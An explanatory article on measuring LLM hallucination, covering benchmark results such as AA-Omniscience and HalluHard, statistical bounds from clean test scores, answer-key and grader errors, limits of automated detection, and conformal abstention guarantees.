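Newer models' more recent training data explains little of the gain, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025. There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the answers. The company publishes only some of the questions, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

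Higher accuracy didn't always come with a lower hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than earlier models, but its hallucination rate was 88%. It gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, roughly as many as Grok 4.

### Low error without wide knowledge

A model can make fewer errors than another model that knows more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered 16% of the original questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5 on its high setting. But it answered 22% wrongly, against 49% for GPT-5.

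Haiku did this by answering less often. When it did give a definite answer, it was wrong 58% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5. A user would have seen fewer wrong answers from Haiku over the whole test, but would have had no more reason to trust any particular answer.

A much smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026. Its rate was 1%, so it answered at most about 1% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with model size, so MiniCPM5-1B probably knew few of the answers and abstained on nearly everything.

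The few answers it gave could still have been unreliable. If it had answered 1% of the questions correctly and 1% incorrectly, half of its answers would have been false despite a hallucination rate of about 1%. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little, and a low rate doesn't show that it can tell which of its answers are right.

Larger models knew more in the original paper, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately in its overall ranking of models, at 10% and 5% of the total. A model that abstained on every question would earn the full 5% for avoiding hallucination but nothing for accuracy.

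### Longer replies with citations

Each AA-Omniscience question asks for one short fact, but people also use language models for explanations that contain many claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such replies in February 2026. Its 950 opening questions covered legal cases (250), academic research (250), medical guidelines (250) and computer programming (200). A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

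For the legal, research and medical conversations, a judging program works through each reply as follows:

1. It picks out individual claims and the sources cited for them.
2. It searches the web for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs.
3. It checks that the source exists and matches the citation, and that it supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

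Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for software packages and functions that don't exist. A reply with even one invented function counts as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that did best with web search.

| Questions | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
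| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5. With search, however, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on legal questions.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than invented content. On the research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking got the source wrong for 28.1% of its claims without search and for 6.4% with it. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 51.6% of its claims. One likely reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

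Rates also rose over the course of a conversation, except in programming, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower. A model's input includes its own earlier replies, so it may build on their mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies came up again later.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning tends to produce longer replies, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

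Differences of a point or two don't deserve much weight, because the judge isn't precise enough. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on whether the source supported each of about 120 claims from the research questions. The judge matched the humans' agreed verdict in 87.9% of cases, while the two humans agreed with each other in 92.5%.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

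A high rate in HalluHard could mean that models invent things freely, or that detailed questions are hard to answer exactly. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some asked about real but obscure subjects, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but asked about artworks and papers that don't exist.

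Models abstained more often when the subject was invented and answered falsely more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains nothing about an invented title but enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer even when it doesn't know the fact.

A test made up only of invented subjects would therefore make models look safer than they are. A model can pass it by detecting that a name is completely unfamiliar, but to avoid giving a false date for a real, obscure painting, it has to detect that it recognises the title but lacks the date.

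GPT-5.2-thinking abstained significantly more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure subjects. DeepSeek's models, however, tended to abstain less with reasoning.

### Why the rates can't be compared

Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience and Opus 4.5's 30% on HalluHard come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that Argon hallucinates about seven times less. Opus 4.5 is also an older model, and HalluHard's published results don't include Argon, Carbon or Fable 5.1.

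The two tests use different denominators. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, so every abstention lowers the rate. Outside programming, HalluHard divides unsupported claims by all the claims a model made, so an abstention changes neither count. Model A in the earlier example has a rate of 50% by AA-Omniscience's method. The same replies would give a rate of 25% by HalluHard's method if each definite answer counted as one claim.

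They also apply different standards. AA-Omniscience compares each answer with a reference answer and does not check sources. In HalluHard, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so a model could score badly while writing nothing false about its subject. HalluHard's rate would be higher if it were measured per reply instead of per claim. At 30% per claim, about 83% of replies with five independent claims would contain at least one hallucination.

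Neither figure estimates how often models are wrong in everyday use, because both tests use questions chosen for their difficulty. The choice of questions can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model. On LongFact, an older test of long replies about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate as low as about 1% without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8%, also without search.

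## What it would take to show that a model never hallucinates

HalluHard's automated judge disagreed with human annotators on about one claim in eight, so even a measured error rate depends on who or what checks the claims. The claim that a model never hallucinates is much harder to judge because it covers every answer the model will ever give. It may seem that only someone who knew everything could make that claim truthfully.

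### Being true and being justified

The claim can be true even if nobody can show it. Someone who said on a hunch that the ten-capitals program never gives a false answer would be right, but would have no justification for saying so.

How much a judge must know to be justified in accepting or rejecting the claim that a model never hallucinates depends on the method. If the judge checks answers one at a time, a single false answer refutes the claim, and the judge needs to know only one fact to recognise it. Confirming the claim this way is far harder, and for a chatbot that answers almost anything, the judge would need to be nearly omniscient.

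Yona and colleagues cite the work of Banerjee and of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli as proof that no computable model can verify every truth. This rules out a program that could judge all possible answers, but judging a single system doesn't require one. A person can check a sample of its answers and accept some remaining doubt, or examine its design and prove that it never outputs a falsehood.

### What a clean test shows

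Suppose a model makes no errors on a test of n questions. Let p be its true error rate, meaning the chance that it gives a false answer to a question from the same source. If the questions are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The judge can reject any value of p that would make a clean result very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest error rate that survives is the solution of:

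(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. So np is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Questions with no errors | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
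| 4,326 | 0.0692% | 0.0693% |

A model that made no errors on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions would therefore have an upper bound of 0.07% on its error rate, which still allows about 690 errors in a million similar questions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million questions without an error, and no finite test can lower it to zero.

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose true error rate is above the bound would finish the test without an error less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n, or 0.11% for SimpleQA.

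The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works for tests that contain errors. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use both this bound and the simpler Hoeffding bound. The Hoeffding bound is much weaker here, since a SimpleQA score with no errors would only lower the upper bound on the error rate to 1.9%.

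Abstentions make a score with no false answers less informative. If a model answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions correctly and abstained on the rest, the upper bound on its rate of false answers across all questions would still be 0.07%. But the bound on its error rate when it answers would be 0.3%, because only 1,000 answers count as evidence.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Future questions resemble the test.** This matters most. SimpleQA consists of short questions with one fixed answer, so a clean score gives no bound for long medical replies, or for a user who deliberately looks for weak points.
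- **The questions are independent.** Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 SimpleQA questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that has learned one of these dates may well have learned others from the same source, so 119 right answers are weaker evidence than they seem.
- **The model stays the same.** Its developers must not train it on the test answers beforehand or change it afterwards.
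- **The judge recognises every false answer.** If the judge catches only a share d of them, at random, the bound becomes 3/(dn). A judge who missed half would double SimpleQA's bound to 0.14%. If the judge shares one of the model's misconceptions, no number of questions will reveal it.

### Mistakes in the answer key

SimpleQA's makers tried hard to get the answers right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had one person write each question and answer and another answer it independently, and kept the question only if the two agreed. They then gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person. An automated grader built on ChatGPT marked 56 of this person's answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56:

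- 15 were right, and the grader had made the mistake.
- 7 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.
- 6 contradicted the source that the third person cited.
- 28 revealed a real problem with the question or its reference answer.

Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark, or about 130 questions, is faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, and some have more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In other cases, good sources disagree, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

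An error rate of 0.07% would mean three wrong answers in the whole test, so there are more than forty faulty questions for every error that a judge would be trying to rule out. A perfect score from a model that answered every question would even be suspicious, because the model must have given the key's wrong answers instead of the true ones.

Haas and colleagues at Google produced a corrected version of SimpleQA. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They then compared the sources for each question and dropped another 145, or 12%, that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. The share of faulty questions in the original test may be lower, because the earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and questions with wrong reference answers are especially likely to be among them.

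They also had to decide how close a number must be to count as right. SimpleQA's answer to a question about UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the original grading counted a reply of 8,333 as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model and questions were the same. The reply of 8,333 is still strictly false, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the tolerance the judge chooses.

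The final version has 1,000 questions and more reliable answers, but even if a model hallucinated on none of the questions, the result would support only an upper bound of 0.3% on its hallucination rate.

### Disagreement among graders

Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to decide whether each reply matches it. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the automated grader on two. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but an error rate of 0.7% is about ten times the 0.07% that a clean score is supposed to establish.

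The same grader can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Haas and colleagues ran it ten times on each reply, with a lot of randomness, to find the replies it graded least consistently. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, but a model replied that she classified three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grader's verdicts varied from run to run on replies like this, and on right answers that came with extra information.

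Haas and colleagues made the grading more consistent by telling the grader to ignore anything that doesn't directly answer the question. This is sensible for a test of short answers, but it means a model could get a perfect score while hallucinating in every reply. For example, it could name the right governor of Assam, add a false date for the end of his term, and still get full marks.

Simpler graders can make many more mistakes than a language model acting as judge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several graders on 100 replies to puzzles about people's schedules. Two methods that count shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes, while the language model made 4. But on 100 short trivia answers, the word-counting methods made no mistakes and the language model made 2.

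### Detecting hallucinations automatically

A program that could determine whether a model hallucinates would help. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied what such a detector would have to learn from. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with a set of true statements. One world is real, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and eventually receives them all. It can also check whether the model would output a given statement.

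After each step, the detector gives a verdict on whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. The verdict may change at first, but after some finite number of steps it must become correct and stay that way. The detector doesn't have to indicate when this has happened.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that if no program can work out from examples of true statements which world is the real one, then no program can use those examples to show that a model never hallucinates. For most lists of possible worlds, no program can identify the real one this way, because true statements never contradict a world in which they and other statements are all true.

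The earlier example with numbers shows the difficulty. Every even number is valid, and the odd numbers are valid either without limit or only up to some limit. Suppose a model outputs every whole number, so it hallucinates only if there is a limit. An opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

1. The opponent shows only even numbers and the number 1. If this continued forever, the limit would be 1, so a working detector must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates.
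2. When it does, the opponent adds 3 and continues with even numbers until the detector reaches the same verdict again.
3. The opponent then adds 5, then 7, and so on.

Every whole number eventually appears, so there is no limit and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has concluded infinitely many times that the model hallucinates, so it never settles on the correct verdict.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the valid numbers are the multiples of some unknown number, and write that no detector exists for it. This seems to be a slip, because the smallest number shown eventually reveals the rule. Their theorem doesn't depend on it.)

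Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector receives every statement, true and false, each with a correct label. It then checks whether the model would output any statement labelled false. It will eventually find one if the model hallucinates, and it will never flag a model that doesn't. In the example, a single odd number labelled "invalid" would be enough to show that the model hallucinates.

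Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. But while the detector can eventually prove that a model hallucinates, its verdict that a model never does is always provisional, because the next label might reveal an error. Whoever supplies the labels must also eventually label every statement correctly, which would require knowing everything. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens if some of the labels are wrong.

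### A guarantee for the average question

A developer who can't guarantee that a model never hallucinates may still be able to guarantee that it rarely does. Conformal methods do this by using questions with known answers to set the threshold at which a system abstains. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version, the system abstains if too few of the model's extra replies to a question agree with its main reply.

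Suppose a developer has 999 calibration questions with known answers and wants the system to answer at most 5% of all questions wrongly. The table gives invented results for six thresholds.

| Agreeing replies required, out of 10 | Questions answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 260 |
| 4 | 840 | 138 |
| 6 | 710 | 84 |
| 8 | 560 | 49 |
| 9 | 450 | 30 |
| 10 | 300 | 14 |

The developer chooses the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/1,000 is no more than 0.05, where k is the number of questions answered wrongly. k can therefore be at most 49, and the lowest threshold that meets this limit is eight agreeing replies.

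The extra 1 allows for the next question. If all 1,000 questions come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to come last. Even if the system gets the new question wrong, it makes at most 50 errors in 1,000, so the chance that the last question is one of them is at most 5%. (The full proof also allows for the fact that the threshold depends on which question comes last.)

The method requires no information about how the model works. It holds even if agreement is a poor sign of accuracy, though the system then abstains more. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested it on the schedule puzzles with a target of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions. A version based on agreement answered 8.2% of new questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. A version based on the probability of the reply had a similar error rate, 8.4%, but abstained on 21.9%.

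These figures depend on the automated judge, which made 4 mistakes in 100. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate from this that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher on average, so the 8.2% might be about 13%.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it doesn't apply to each answer. Suppose 90% of questions are about geography and 10% are about medicines. A system that gets 1% of the geography questions and 41% of the medical questions wrong meets the 5% target exactly, but a nurse who asks only about medicines gets a false answer 41% of the time.

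The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Developers who want 95% confidence that their own threshold meets the target need a larger margin. With the Hoeffding bound, they could allow only 11 errors in the 999 questions, instead of 49.

A model can meet a target of zero under this rule only by abstaining on everything, because (k + 1)/1,000 is never below 1/1,000.

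### Errors among the answers given

In the invented example, the system answers 560 questions and gets 49 wrong, so 8.75% of its answers are false even though it meets the 5% target. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to the earlier guarantee for this reason. Users can see whether a system has answered, so they want to know how likely a given answer is to be right.

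The method fixes how often the system answers and then calculates a minimum for the share of its answers that are right. Across six sets of questions, an average of 25.0% of its answers were wrong, the lowest share among the methods compared. The proof also treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the true probability of a right answer, when it is only an estimate, so the calculated minimum is less certain than claimed.

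Dong and Shinnou handle that uncertainty explicitly. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers given. They then choose the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the bound below the target. To allow for the number of thresholds they try, they divide the permitted chance of failure by it. (The algorithm printed in their paper omits this division and takes its thresholds from the calibration data, so the theorem doesn't cover it as written.)

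With a 5% target and 95% confidence, their method would reject every threshold in the invented table. Even when all ten replies agree, the system gets 14 of 300 answers wrong, an error rate of 4.7%, and the upper bound on that rate is at least 7%. The method would then report that the target is unattainable, which is more useful than a threshold that only appears to meet it. It would report the same for a target of zero, however many calibration questions the system answered correctly.

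### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Questions drawn independently from one source meet this assumption, but it fails when a system is calibrated on trivia and then used in a hospital.

A guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied language models that see each other's answers. It examined a related kind of guarantee, that a system's set of possible answers will contain the right one 90% of the time. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, the set contained the right one only 74% of the time. The system had been calibrated without that pressure, so the calibration no longer described how the model behaved.

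Researchers have found partial fixes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and its guarantee held up better than the standard method's when the subject changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of question types and includes a test on detecting hallucinations. Its guarantee requires a program that reliably estimates how likely each question is to belong to each type. Both methods still depend on an assumption about what changes, so neither protects against a kind of question that nobody anticipated.

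### Proving that a design is sound

A judge can avoid assumptions about future questions by examining the model's design instead of its answers. For example, a program could answer "No" to "Is N a prime number?" only after it has found two whole numbers greater than 1 and multiplied them to get N, and otherwise abstain. Any number with such factors isn't prime, so the program is never wrong. This argument covers every N, including any that a hostile user might choose, and the judge doesn't have to know whether any of these numbers is prime.

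The same reasoning applies to a system that outputs only what a proof checker has accepted. Such a system is sound but incomplete. The judge has to trust the axioms, the checker and the translation of each question into formal terms. The judge also has to trust that the system outputs nothing the checker hasn't accepted and that the computer runs it correctly, but doesn't have to be able to find the proofs independently.

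The proof checker could itself be faulty. Someone can prove that its code accepts only valid proofs, but then has to rely on whatever checked that proof. Eventually they have to rely on something people trust for other reasons, such as a program short enough for several experts to read in full. So the judge never has complete certainty, but the remaining doubt concerns a few fixed things and doesn't grow with the number of questions, whereas it does grow when each answer carries its own small risk.

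The translation is the exception, because every new question needs one. Suppose a user asks, "Is there a smaller number for every number?" The answer is yes if "number" includes negative whole numbers, but no if it means only 0, 1, 2 and so on, because nothing in that list is smaller than 0. If the question is mistranslated, the checker could still accept a valid proof about the wrong kind of number.

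A designer can settle the translation once by accepting only questions of a fixed form, as the program for prime numbers does. If a language model translates ordinary English instead, the judge must test samples again. Finding no mistakes in 1,000 translations would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of mistranslation, however reliable the checker is.

A user who can read the formal statement can check the translation directly, without knowing the answer. For example, mathematicians can agree that a formal statement correctly expresses Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it is true.
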